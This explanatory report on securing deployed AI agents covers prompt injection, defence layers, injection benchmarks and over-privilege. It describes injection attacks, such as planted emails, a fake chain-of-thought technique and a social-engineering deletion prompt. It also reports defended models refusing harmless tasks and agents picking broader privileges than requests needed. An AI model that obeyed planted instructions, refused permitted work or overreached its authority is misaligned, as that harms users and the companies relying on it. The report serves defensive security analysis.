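# Model alignment and system security in deployed AI products

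## What are the model layer and the system layer of an AI product?

An AI product such as a chatbot, a coding assistant or an email helper consists of a trained model and the ordinary software around it. The model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted so that the model continues text in useful ways. On its own, the model can only produce more text. The software supplies its input, runs the commands it writes, stores the passwords and keeps the logs.

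The *model layer* is the model's weights and the behaviour that training put into them, including refusing harmful requests and resisting manipulation. The *system layer* is everything else in the product, including tools, permissions, credentials, data access, network limits and monitoring. Alignment belongs to the model layer. It is the degree to which a model tries to do what its developers and users legitimately want, within the limits they set. The safety of a company's files depends on both layers, and researchers disagree about how far a strong layer can make up for a weak one.

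The disagreement matters most for agents. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, says that "agent" has no settled definition. The term usually means a model that runs in a loop, calling tools and acting on the results. The software that runs the loop is called the harness.

### One request, step by step

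A company might have an AI assistant that can search its email, read its shared files and send messages. An employee in purchasing asks it to find out why a supplier's delivery is late, check the contract for a penalty clause, and write to the warehouse manager with the new date.

The employee chooses the task. Before her request is processed, the company's login service checks her identity and automatically rejects any wrong password, whatever explanation she gives. The harness then assembles the text that the model will read, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the employee's request and a list of the available tools. This step involves no judgement because the harness's programmers made the choices in advance.

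The model reads all this and writes a tool call, a structured line that names a tool and fills in its arguments. Here, the call is a mailbox search for the supplier's name. The model selects what to search for but enforces nothing, because a tool call is only a request until other software carries it out.

A carelessly designed harness runs every call it receives. A better design first checks each call against a policy that determines, for example, whether an employee may use a particular tool or whether a message may go to a particular address. Security engineers call the component that does this a reference monitor. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and two security groups, adds that every request must go through the monitor, a condition that is hard to meet.

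The harness also needs a credential to search the mailbox, typically a digital token that the mail server accepts as authorisation. If the token covers this employee alone, the server returns only her mail. If every user's requests use one administrator's token, the server will return anybody's mail, and only the model's choice of search terms prevents a junior employee from reading the director's. In both cases, the server enforces the permissions that someone in the IT department chose for the token, perhaps months earlier.

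The data store returns the matching messages, some of which come from outside the company, and the harness pastes them into the text that the model reads. The model then opens the contract and writes a second tool call that would send a note to the warehouse manager, choosing both the recipient and the wording. The harness may check the address against a list, or show the employee the draft and wait for her approval. Finally, the model writes its reply to her. The model made nearly every choice about how to do the task, but every check that could stop a wrong choice was outside the model.

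### How an outsider gets in

Suppose one of the outside emails contains a hidden paragraph telling the assistant to forward every message that mentions bank details to an address the sender controls. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content the model reads so that the model serves the attacker. The Frontier Model Forum uses nearly the same example and calls it *indirect* injection, to distinguish it from *direct* injection, in which the user types the malicious text. Direct injection overlaps with what most people call a jailbreak, an input worded to get the model to do something it was trained to refuse. Indirect injection differs from a jailbreak mainly in who gets hurt. A jailbreak is the user's own attempt to get around the developer's rules, whereas indirect injection usually harms the user, who may never see the planted text.

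The weakness comes from how language models work. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the attack with an older one on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this completely by making the database engine keep commands and data separate. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the employee's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens (words and word fragments) and predicts the next token. Training can teach the model to give less weight to instructions inside emails, but David C doubts that this will ever fully prevent the attack.

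He proposes a different comparison, to the confused deputy problem, in which someone without access tricks a program that has it into using that access for them. The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its engineers had given a compiler permission to write in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the billing records were lost.

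Hardy insists that the code was correct when its authors wrote it and became wrong when someone later added the permission. The compiler then had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and could not specify which one it was using for each file. His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises writing to it. A user would pass the compiler a capability for the debugging file along with the request, but would have no capability for the billing file.

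The email assistant is in the same position as the compiler. It is allowed to read the employee's mail and send messages. The stranger isn't allowed to do either, but can get the assistant to do both by writing a paragraph. Hardy could repair the compiler, but the assistant's problem is worse. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, because they can't rule one out. If a company can't accept the remaining risk, he adds, the task may be a poor use for a language model.

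### Three kinds of protection

Several things could stop the forwarding of the bank details, and they differ in what an attacker has to do to beat them.

The first protection is the model's trained behaviour, which leads it to disregard the planted paragraph and carry on with the late delivery. Developers produce this behaviour through further training, including reinforcement learning, and by teaching the model to give the system prompt priority over text from third parties. *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account by Claude's developer, Anthropic, states that such measures shape what an agent tends to do without changing what it is able to do.

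A learned safeguard is a classifier or a second model that inspects the main model's inputs or outputs and flags or blocks them. It sits outside the main model's weights, so a company can add or remove it without retraining that model. But the safeguard is also trained, so it makes mistakes too. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an automatic mode in which a classifier approves or stops commands in place of the user. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and lets through about 17% of "overeager" actions, which go beyond what the user wanted.

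Enforced controls are rules that ordinary software applies whatever the model writes. If the assistant's send tool accepts only addresses inside the company, the forwarding call fails however the planted paragraph is worded. Most such rules are guided by two ideas, least privilege and sandboxing. Least privilege means giving a component only the permissions its task requires, so an assistant that answers questions about deliveries has no access to payroll. Sandboxing means running a program in an isolated environment that limits what it can reach. Anthropic reasons that a credential that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether through a careless user, a model that finds an unexpected workaround, or an attacker.

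Enforced controls can fail too, through a badly chosen rule or a bug in the software that applies it. The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes the host operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the reference monitor in this base, but excludes the model. A company that gives its assistant an administrator's token and relies on the model to ignore malicious instructions in emails has in effect added the model to the base.

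The system prompt is part of the system layer because the harness supplies it, but it works only by influencing the model. In its system card (a published test report) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found that safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests, compared with the same model without a system prompt. Still, a system prompt instruction that forbids outside recipients relies on the model to comply, while a send tool that rejects outside addresses enforces the restriction, though product descriptions can make the two sound alike.

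The word "safeguards" is also ambiguous. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model, and that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards which allow general release. The safeguards that distinguish Fable must therefore lie outside the model. David C, by contrast, writes of "deterministic (non-LLM) safeguards", which are enforced controls. Anthropic's own usage also varies. *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* separates a model's own robustness from the safeguards surrounding its use, while the company's account of containment groups classifiers with training under the heading of the model. A customer who reads that a product has strong safeguards therefore can't tell whether they are classifiers or fixed rules. It helps to ask the vendor whether rewording an input could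 ever change the outcome, as it could with a classifier.

### What each kind of test observes

Model developers and security firms test different things. To test a model, developers send it many prompts, planted texts and simulated tool results, and score its responses. The Opus 5 system card, for example, covers malicious use of coding agents, influence operations, and resistance to prompt injection in coding, computer use and web browsing. Security firms run penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a working system through any weakness within an agreed scope.

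| | Model test | Penetration test |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The model's responses | The running product and its surroundings |
| Typical finding | An attack success rate: the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal | A working route to data or control, through whichever component gave way |
| For the email assistant | How often a planted paragraph produces a forwarding call | Whether one employee's session can open another's mailbox |
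| Likely to miss | The customer's own permissions, credentials and network rules | Model failures too rare to appear in a few days of attempts |

Some security flaws don't involve the model. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported several vulnerabilities in Claude Code to Anthropic, three of which let an attacker's code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, a developer downloads a project to review it, and its settings file contains a command. Claude Code used to read that file at startup, before asking "Do you trust this folder?", and run the command. The model made no decision, so the flaw could not have affected its score on any test. Anthropic fixed this by making the software wait for the developer's answer before reading the file.

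Other failures arise only when the two layers are combined. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) distinguish these risks, such as one tool's output setting off a chain of further tool calls, from those that remain after testers have examined a model in isolation. To look for both, they attacked a complete research assistant made by NVIDIA and published 10,796 recorded runs of it.

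### What "reduces the need" can mean

People disagree about whether a good model reduces the need to secure and test the rest of the product. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that, with few exceptions, nobody can settle a safety question by looking at a model alone. Their main example was a phishing email. The message may be an ordinary request to click a link, while the harm is in the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. They were writing mainly about misuse and thought the argument applied less strongly to prompt injection. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objected that the claim was too sweeping. It argued that some measures make sense at the model level and others at the system level, and that choosing between them takes case-by-case judgement.

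Part of the difficulty is that "reduces the need" has at least three meanings, which a little arithmetic can separate. Suppose the email assistant receives *n* poisoned emails a year. Let *p* be the chance that one of them gets the model to issue the forwarding call, *q* the chance that the system layer lets the call through, and *D* the loss from a leak. The expected yearly loss by this route is *n* × *p* × *q* × *D*.

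In the first sense, a better model lowers the probability of harm, *p*. If nothing else changes, the expected loss falls in proportion. But Anthropic reports that while training and safeguards have steadily made failure less likely, the possible damage, *D*, has grown because people give a more dependable agent more access. A year earlier, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that access is now routine. When *p* falls and *D* rises, their product, the expected loss, can rise or fall.

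The second meaning concerns the benefit of each added control. Suppose a company receives 1,000 poisoned emails a year, each leak costs $100,000, and a rule on recipients would stop nine in ten forwarding calls. If the model gives way to one poisoned email in 100, the rule saves $900,000 a year. If it gives way to one in 10,000, the rule saves $9,000, and the company might reasonably decide that the inconvenience outweighs the saving. These numbers are invented, and the calculation holds only if attackers don't adapt and every loss requires a mistake by the model. The second condition fails for the settings-file flaw in Claude Code, which doesn't depend on how often the model gives way. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts a version of this second claim, granting that a robust and well-behaved model can reduce the burden on other defences, but denies that security may rest on the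 model alone.

The third meaning is permission to skip tests, and it requires more than the other two. The arithmetic treated *q* as known, but a real company doesn't know it until somebody checks. A low *p* from the model's developer doesn't show whether the company's own IT department issued one administrator's token for everyone. So even if a company is right that its model has made a leak unlikely, and right to drop a control that is no longer worth its cost, it still has no grounds for leaving the mailbox permissions untested.

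## How well do current models resist attack by themselves?

In the arithmetic for the email assistant, *p* was the chance that one poisoned email gets the model to make the forwarding call. Developers now publish estimates of *p*, which fell sharply during 2026 but depend heavily on the attacker. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5 range from 0.2% of attempts against a fixed collection of attacks to 91% against a well-practised automated attacker, though the 91% figure needs some qualification.

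### How developers train resistance

Developers start by ranking instructions by source. The system prompt outranks the user's request, and text that arrives through a tool, such as an email or a web page, counts only as material for the user's task. OpenAI calls this ranking the instruction hierarchy. The harness marks where each piece of text begins and ends, but the model learns to respect those marks only through training.

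Worked examples of good behaviour teach some of this, but they cover only a little of what an attacker might write. Developers therefore add adversarial training, in which one model attacks another and the second learns from the attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI trained its attacker, GPT-Red, by self-play. GPT-Red wrote prompts, defender models responded, and GPT-Red earned a reward when a defender violated a higher-priority instruction. OpenAI then used these attacks to strengthen GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna.

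One technique, Fake Chain-of-Thought, presumably plants text that resembles the model's own reasoning. It succeeded more than 95% of the time against the older GPT-5.1 and less than 10% against Sol. GPT-Red also attacked a working agent called Vendy, which ran a vending machine in an OpenAI office. It got Vendy to lower its prices, offer an item worth over $100 for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

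This kind of training can make a defender too cautious. The email assistant has to read the supplier's message to find the new delivery date, and sometimes the user wants it to do what an email asks, such as filling in an attached form. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore describes the aim as strengthening resistance while preserving the ability to finish legitimate tasks. Astra, released in September 2026, went through a larger version of the GPT-Red training.

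Another risk is that the defender learns to resist only the attacker it trained against. OpenAI checked for this in its jailbreak tests by taking half the prompts in each fixed set from an attacker that had produced no training data. It also tested Astra against attackers that were not used in training and could revise their approach over several turns. Astra did better than earlier models in both tests. This is decent evidence that the training generalises, although the tests covered jailbreaks by a user, not instructions hidden in a document.

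### How testers measure it

The easiest test to run is a fixed set of attacks, which testers collect once and use on every new model so that scores are easy to compare. But people usually wrote those attacks against older models, without looking for the new model's weaknesses. Fixed sets also become less informative once models score near the maximum. Thousands of red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) contributed to one such benchmark, Agent Red Teaming, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 announced that it was being retired as a main measure because Claude models had scored near the maximum for several releases.

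Adaptive attackers revise their attacks according to how the target responds. Anthropic tests its models with Shade, a tool from the security firm Gray Swan that combines automated search, reinforcement learning and advice from human experts. In the coding version, Shade gets 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. The test is less adaptive than it sounds, because Gray Swan trains the attacker on those scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against the latest ones. A new model's score therefore partly measures whether attacks learned against earlier ones still work.

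In a bug bounty, human experts attack live models for prize money. Gray Swan ran one for a week in 2026 with 11 new scenarios, and hid the identity of each model from the contestants. Anthropic reports that attempts succeeded 0.19% of the time against both Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, 1.41% against the older Sonnet 4.6, 3.08% against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 6.66% against Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each contestant could score only once per scenario on each model, so these rates reflect how hard it was to find a working attack and leave out the repeated use a criminal would make of it.

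The choice of test method matters. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 0.19% of attempts in the bounty, 0.5% in the fixed Gray Swan set described next, and 7.03% in coding tasks with Shade as the attacker. A customer who sees only one of these rates could misjudge the model's resistance by a factor of almost 40. Both the scenarios and the attackers differ, so the numbers don't isolate the effect of the method.

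### The Gray Swan injection test

The broadest comparison between companies comes from a fixed set of attacks that Gray Swan built with several model developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Red-teamers competed to plant instructions that would make an agent do something irreversible, such as sending out private data, destroying files or making a payment. The 28 scenarios covered coding, software tool use, and computer use, where the agent operates a screen with mouse and keyboard. The organisers removed duplicates from the successful attacks and kept 1,130 that worked well across different models.

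Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time with fifteen. The rates for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. Single attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, a higher rate than attackers achieved with fifteen attempts against Opus 5.

Gray Swan later added nine scenarios and about 670 attacks. Anthropic used the enlarged set for Claude Fable 5.1 in September, and OpenAI used a nearly identical one for Astra. The table gives the chance that at least one of fifteen attempts succeeds, for each version of the set. Fable 5's score on the first version comes from a chart reproduced in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

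| Model | First set (1,130 attacks) | Enlarged set (about 1,800 attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
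| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | – |

These models date from September 2026 or earlier. Anthropic released a newer one, Claude Fable 5.2, on November 9.

The companies' results aren't directly comparable. On the first set, Gray Swan tested the Claude models without added safeguards but tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have had safeguards. That difference should favour Anthropic's competitors, so it can't explain Anthropic's lead. The choice of target models in the competition can also distort the ranking, in either direction. Contestants tailor their attacks to the target models, so those models do worse afterwards on the attacks collected there. Anthropic warns against comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the rest for this reason, and by September it had stopped reporting scores for models that had been targets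 in recent competitions. OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards switched on, so Astra's 8.5% reflects those safeguards as well as the model.

The two columns show how much a score depends on the attacks in the set. Opus 5, Fable 5 and Sol all did worse on the enlarged set, though the models were the same. A change in the second round may also have affected the Claude models' scores. Anthropic required its standard classifiers to stay on, and when one flagged a request as a cybersecurity risk, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead of the model under test. For Fable 5, harder attacks are the better explanation and the substitution is an unlikely cause, because attacks succeeded slightly less often on the requests Opus 4.8 answered (1.13%) than on those Fable 5 answered itself (1.43%).

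The best scores also rest on very few successful attacks. Gray Swan ran 7,124 trials on Fable 5.1, and five attacks succeeded, one of them against the substitute. If the trials were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.02% to 0.16%, but the true uncertainty is larger because many trials shared a scenario. An attacker with fifteen attempts succeeded 4.1% of the time in computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. A company whose agent clicks through web pages can therefore expect a higher rate than the headline 1.0%.

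### Why repeated attempts don't multiply neatly

If every attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, then one attempt fails with probability 1 − *p* and *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For Opus 5 on the first Gray Swan set, *p* is 0.2% and *k* is 15, so the formula gives about 3.0%, but testers observed 2.0%. Rounding can explain only part of the difference, because even 0.15%, the lowest value that rounds to 0.2%, gives 2.2%. The formula's result is also too high for Opus 4.8 (7.2% against an observed 5.5%) and much too high for Sol (38% against 20.0%).

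The formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* overestimates the success rate after *k* attempts because it treats them as independent draws with the same *p*, when some scenarios are much easier to break than others. In an invented set of 100 scenarios, 99 are immune and each attempt on the last one works 20% of the time. The average success rate for a single attempt is 0.2%, the same as for Opus 5. After fifteen attempts, the attacker has almost certainly broken the weak scenario and none of the others, so the overall rate is just under 1%, and more attempts would hardly raise it. Whenever *p* varies between scenarios, applying the formula to the average *p* gives an overestimate, because the curve flattens as *p* rises.

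Anthropic's other tests show the same clustering. When Shade attacked Opus 5 in 14 computer-use scenarios, with 200 attempts at each, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, or about 15 out of 2,800. Anthropic reports that every success was in one scenario, where about one attempt in thirteen succeeded. If all attempts had been equally likely to succeed, around nine scenarios would have had at least one success.

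Most customers may be safer than the average suggests, because their products resemble one of the resistant scenarios. For the few whose products resemble the weak scenario, the attack success rate is more than ten times the average, and an attacker who keeps trying will almost certainly succeed. Customers can't tell from the published averages which group they are in.

Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. The fifteen attempts in the Gray Swan figures come from a list written beforehand, but a live attacker learns from each failure. The tenth attempt may therefore have a better chance than the first, and in that case the formula's answer is too low.

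### What small rates mean at product scale

The company in the earlier example received 1,000 poisoned emails a year. If each has a 0.2% chance of success, the company should expect two successful attacks a year, and the chance of at least one is about 86% if the attempts are independent. At Sol's 3.1% rate, it should expect 31. An email provider whose customers receive a total of ten million poisoned emails should expect 20,000 successful attacks at a 0.2% success rate.

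These are illustrations, not forecasts. The Gray Swan attacks had already worked on several models, so an ordinary malicious email would probably succeed less often, though a skilled attacker won't send an ordinary one. TechRepublic similarly notes that OpenAI's percentages measure how often attacks succeeded in test environments, not the probability of a breach in a real product.

Attacks at this scale are also correlated. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing any particular victim. If the wording works on one agent, it will probably work on many others that run the same model with a similar harness. The expected number of successes stays the same, but they happen together. Instead of a couple of leaks each year at every company, there might be several years with few leaks, then one in which the same email causes leaks from thousands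 of mailboxes. An insurer or a provider would find that pattern much harder to absorb, and an average success rate doesn't reveal it.

### OpenAI's figures and the choice of attacker

OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, the same system it uses in training. TechRepublic reports that Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, the kind a user types. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. For Astra, OpenAI reports resistance rates of 99.99% on direct attacks and 99.79% on indirect ones. The indirect failure rate fell by a factor of 18 in one generation, from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra.

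Gray Swan's attacks show a smaller gain. An attacker with fifteen attempts beat Sol 27.0% of the time and Astra 8.5%, about a threefold improvement. Using the formula to convert these rates to a single attempt raises the improvement only to about 3.5-fold. Astra trained against GPT-Red, so one would expect it to do better against GPT-Red than against unfamiliar attackers. The gap between the eighteenfold improvement against GPT-Red and the 3.5-fold improvement here gives only a rough idea of how much better, because the scenarios also differ and Gray Swan tested Astra with safeguards on.

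The two tests disagree about which model is safest. Luna is the most resistant of the three GPT-5.6 models in OpenAI's indirect figures, and Sol is the least. On the first Gray Swan set, Sol is the most resistant at 20.0%, followed by Terra at 30.4% and Luna at 43.9%. The differences in OpenAI's test are small and could be partly noise, but those in Gray Swan's are larger.

In a third test, OpenAI gave an agent a browsing task with no internet connection, where it could find a simulated message board. Posts on the board urged the agent to take actions such as disclosing private information or approving illicit access. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. Astra engaged with the board in 27% of runs and never followed them. OpenAI had designed and repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% rate is weak evidence about everyday use. Still, Sol followed unwanted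 instructions far more often when they came as messages from other agents than when they came through GPT-Red's indirect attacks, fewer than 4% of which succeed against it.

### Is prompt injection nearly solved?

Several results suggest that models are getting better at resisting attack. On the first Gray Swan set, the attack success rate within fifteen attempts was almost two thirds lower for Opus 5 than for its predecessor, and two months later Fable 5.1 reached 1.0% on a harder set. Human experts in the bug bounty, who were writing new attacks for money, succeeded about one seventh as often against Sonnet 5 as against Sonnet 4.6. The Decoder made a stronger claim in its headline about browser agents, but the zero success rate behind it was for Opus 5 combined with its safeguards. According to the same article, OpenAI admitted in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

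In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally shown attack success rates near zero. Using attacks adapted to each defence, they broke all twelve, most of them more than 90% of the time. The original rates were low because the defences' developers had tested them on attacks that took no account of the defence.

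Those defences were research proposals for models that are now old. Newer results from Gray Swan partly answer whether the finding still holds after the large training efforts of 2026. Gray Swan built a stronger Shade attacker for coding, trained for longer and on a wider variety of attacks, and ran it on the same 40 scenarios. Anthropic published the results alongside those of the previous attacker. Sonnet 5 gives the cleanest comparison, because no substitute model answered for it in the earlier run. With its reasoning mode on, its failure rate rose from 0.3% of attempts to 19.47%, and the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from 7 to 36. Opus 5's failure rate rose from 2.68% to 90.93%, with at least one successful attack in every scenario. Some of the Opus 5 failures came from Opus 4.8, which answered the requests that the cybersecurity classifier flagged, but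 Anthropic confirms that attacks also succeeded against Opus 5 itself.

Anthropic regards this as a stress test rather than a simulation of real attacks. Gray Swan optimised the attacker on the same scenarios it was scored on and allowed 200 attempts at each. A real attacker doesn't know how the target has deployed the model, and repeated failures make detection more likely. This is a reasonable objection to reading 91% as a risk estimate, but a weaker reason to dismiss the result, because anybody can pay for access to the same model and practise on a home-made copy of a common product, where failures alert nobody. The attacker would still have to guess at the victim's system prompt and documents, and neither the 0.2% nor the 91% figure measures how much that guesswork lowers the success rate.

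Later models weaken the 2025 verdict but do not overturn it. Attacks copied from public collections now mostly fail, and finding a new one takes more skill or computing time than before. A low attack success rate on a fixed set still shows only that a model withstands the attacks in that set. When leading models faced a better attacker in 2026, success rates rose, as they had for the twelve defences.

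Fable 5.1 may be an exception. Its overall failure rate against the stronger attacker was 56.87%, but all the failures came from Opus 4.8, which answered about 64% of the requests. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Some attacks succeeded against Opus 5 and Fable 5, so Fable 5.1 does look stronger. However, it answered only the requests that the cybersecurity classifier let through, and the classifier may well have diverted the most dangerous attacks to Opus 4.8. Running the same attacker with the substitution switched off would settle this, but outside testers can't do that because Anthropic now requires external evaluations of its models to keep the blocking classifiers on.

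## Can a model know what it is authorised to do?

A model could resist every planted instruction and still exceed its authority. Suppose the email assistant runs on an administrator's token and no attacker is involved. It searches every mailbox in the company for the cause of the late delivery, then sends the warehouse manager a correct explanation based on the director's email, which the employee using the assistant isn't allowed to read.

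Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that training cannot reliably prevent this, because the text a model reads doesn't contain the fact that makes the search wrong. They want developers to enforce authority outside the model, and they see some of their evidence as a reason to remove the model's own defences.

### Harmful text and harmful actions

One argument starts from the difference between producing text and taking actions. Disinformation does the same damage whoever asked for it, so a developer can prevent the harm by training a model on labelled examples to withhold it. A command to delete a customer's account contains nothing harmful, but carrying it out is routine when an administrator ordered it and damaging when a stranger did. The command looks the same in both cases.

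Li and Zhao write *A* for the authority the user has granted and auth(*a*) for the authority that an action *a* exercises. They call an action aligned when it meets three conditions:

- **Competence**, *C*(*a*) = 1, if the action accomplishes what the user intended.
- **Restraint**, *R*(*a*) = 1, if auth(*a*) ⊆ *A*, meaning that the action uses no authority beyond what the user granted.
- **Resistance**, *B*(*a*) = 1, if the action doesn't carry out an attacker's instruction.

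All three must hold at once, so the overall measure is *C* × *R* × *B*. They contrast it with a refusal score, which gives a model one point for refusing a request labelled malicious or for complying with a request labelled benign. Here is how both measures treat three responses to the employee's request, which is benign:

| What the assistant does | Refusal score | *C* | *R* | *B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
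| Searches her own mailbox and writes to the warehouse | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Searches every mailbox and writes to the warehouse | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Declines to help | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first two responses get the same refusal score, although one of them exposes the director's mail. The score depends only on the label and on whether the model refused, which are the same for both. A larger test set would not help, because the score does not account for the authority used.

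However, the formula describes current injection tests poorly. If an email contains a planted instruction, the best response is to ignore it and finish the job, but that would count as a failure to refuse under a refusal score. Gray Swan's test instead counts whether the attacker achieved their goal, so it measures *B* directly. It still cannot detect the company-wide search, because nobody planted an instruction to search.

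### Defence training that backfires

Li and Zhao make two falsifiable claims. The first is that safety training can make a model less safe. The second is that no training on inputs and outputs can teach a model to act safely, because the input doesn't contain intent or authority and the model can learn only surface signs of them.

Li and Zhao support the first claim mainly with their earlier experiment, *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), which tested three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with and without training against prompt injection. One defence, StruQ, uses tags to separate instructions from data and trains the model to respect that separation. Another, SecAlign, trains the model to prefer safe responses over ones that carry out an attack. Meta's version of SecAlign adds a separate message role for untrusted content.

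The models attempted 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, messaging, banking and travel work. Models defended with StruQ or SecAlign failed at the first step on roughly 47 to 77% of the tasks, compared with about 3% for undefended models. They had read only the system instructions and the task by then, so a suspicious document could not have caused the failures. The StruQ models mostly produced malformed tool calls, while the SecAlign models refused. For example, when the Llama model defended with SecAlign was given file tools and asked to find a quarterly report, it replied that it couldn't access files.

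A failed first step didn't always ruin the task. Llama with StruQ failed at the first step 77% of the time but still completed 80.4% of tasks, compared with 86.6% for undefended Llama, because the harness let it try again. Adding SecAlign to Mistral cut task completion from 50.5% to 1.0%. Meta's version of SecAlign failed at the first step only 5.2% of the time and completed 85.6% of tasks. The damage depends heavily on the defence and the model.

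In one attack, the attacker asked the agent to delete user 7731 to demonstrate the account-deletion feature "as part of QA testing". Undefended Llama refused because it had no proof of permission, while Llama defended with StruQ issued the deletion command. Across all the attacks in this social-engineering group, the defended model complied 78% of the time, compared with 22% for the undefended one.

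Those percentages are weak evidence of how often the defence backfires. The social-engineering prompts belong to a set of 289 attacks, and Li and Zhao chose 160 of them because undefended models had refused them and defended ones had complied. A set built that way would make the defence look harmful even if it helped on most attacks. Li and Zhao acknowledge that the set is meant to show what kinds of failure occur and cannot be used to estimate overall performance. The example does show that training can remove a sensible refusal the model already had.

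The test of Meta's version is fairer to the defence. When attack prompts arrived as ordinary user messages, the model refused 68.0% of them, against 79.6% for its undefended base model. Putting the attacks in the untrusted role raised the rate to 79.6%, the same as with no defence. *The Autonomy Tax* treats this role as circular, since a developer would have to identify the attacks in advance to label them. That objection is weak for an agent, because the harness can mark all text from tools as untrusted, whether or not it contains an attack.

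In one trial in *The Autonomy Tax*, the harness did that. The model completed 89.7% of the tasks, though about a quarter of them had attack-like phrases in the tool results. Li and Zhao count the trial as a failure of the defence because the model never warned about the phrases or refused. But an agent that ignores a planted phrase and finishes its work is doing what its user wants.

A developer can train an agent to resist injection and still make it better at its tasks. OpenAI's adversarial training made Astra more resistant to injection, and OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, compared with 65.7% for Sol. Many other things changed between the two models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the defence.

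### Excess privilege without an attacker

The evidence on restraint is more relevant to the company-wide search. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models current in spring 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without an attacker. The researchers built sets of tools for email, online shopping and file management, and "skills", which are written guides to a type of job that include its limits. They ranked every tool and skill on five levels, from looking at data to bulk or administrative control, and hid the ranks from the models.

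The broad tools were designed to be easier to use. A model had to name a folder and an account to count messages with the narrowest email tool, but it could summarise the whole inbox with a top-level tool that took no arguments. Many real products are similar, because developers who want a convenient tool remove the fields that would have limited it.

In the first part, each model read 600 requests and picked a skill for each. Failure rates ran from 35.5% for Opus 4.7 to 52.7% for GPT-5.4, and in most failures the model picked a broader skill than the request needed. In the second part, the models received an assigned skill and its full guide for each of 1,543 requests, and chose which tools to use. Between 45.2% and 66.6% of the answers failed.

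Li and Zhao summarise these results by saying that least-privilege behaviour holds for under 15% of requests. They calculated this figure by multiplying two rates of exactly correct answers from separate sets of requests, and did not observe any model doing the whole sequence. For Opus 4.7, the best model, 54.8% × 26.1% gives 14.3%.

Excess privilege was common in these models, but the 15% figure does not mean they overreached 85% of the time. An exactly correct answer is a stricter standard than staying within one's authority. A model that picks too few tools fails that standard without using any excess authority, and one that adds a single harmless lookup counts as over-privileged. Online shopping also lowers the average, since no model chose exactly the right tools there more than 2.2% of the time. For email alone, the same multiplication gives Opus 4.7 about 31%.

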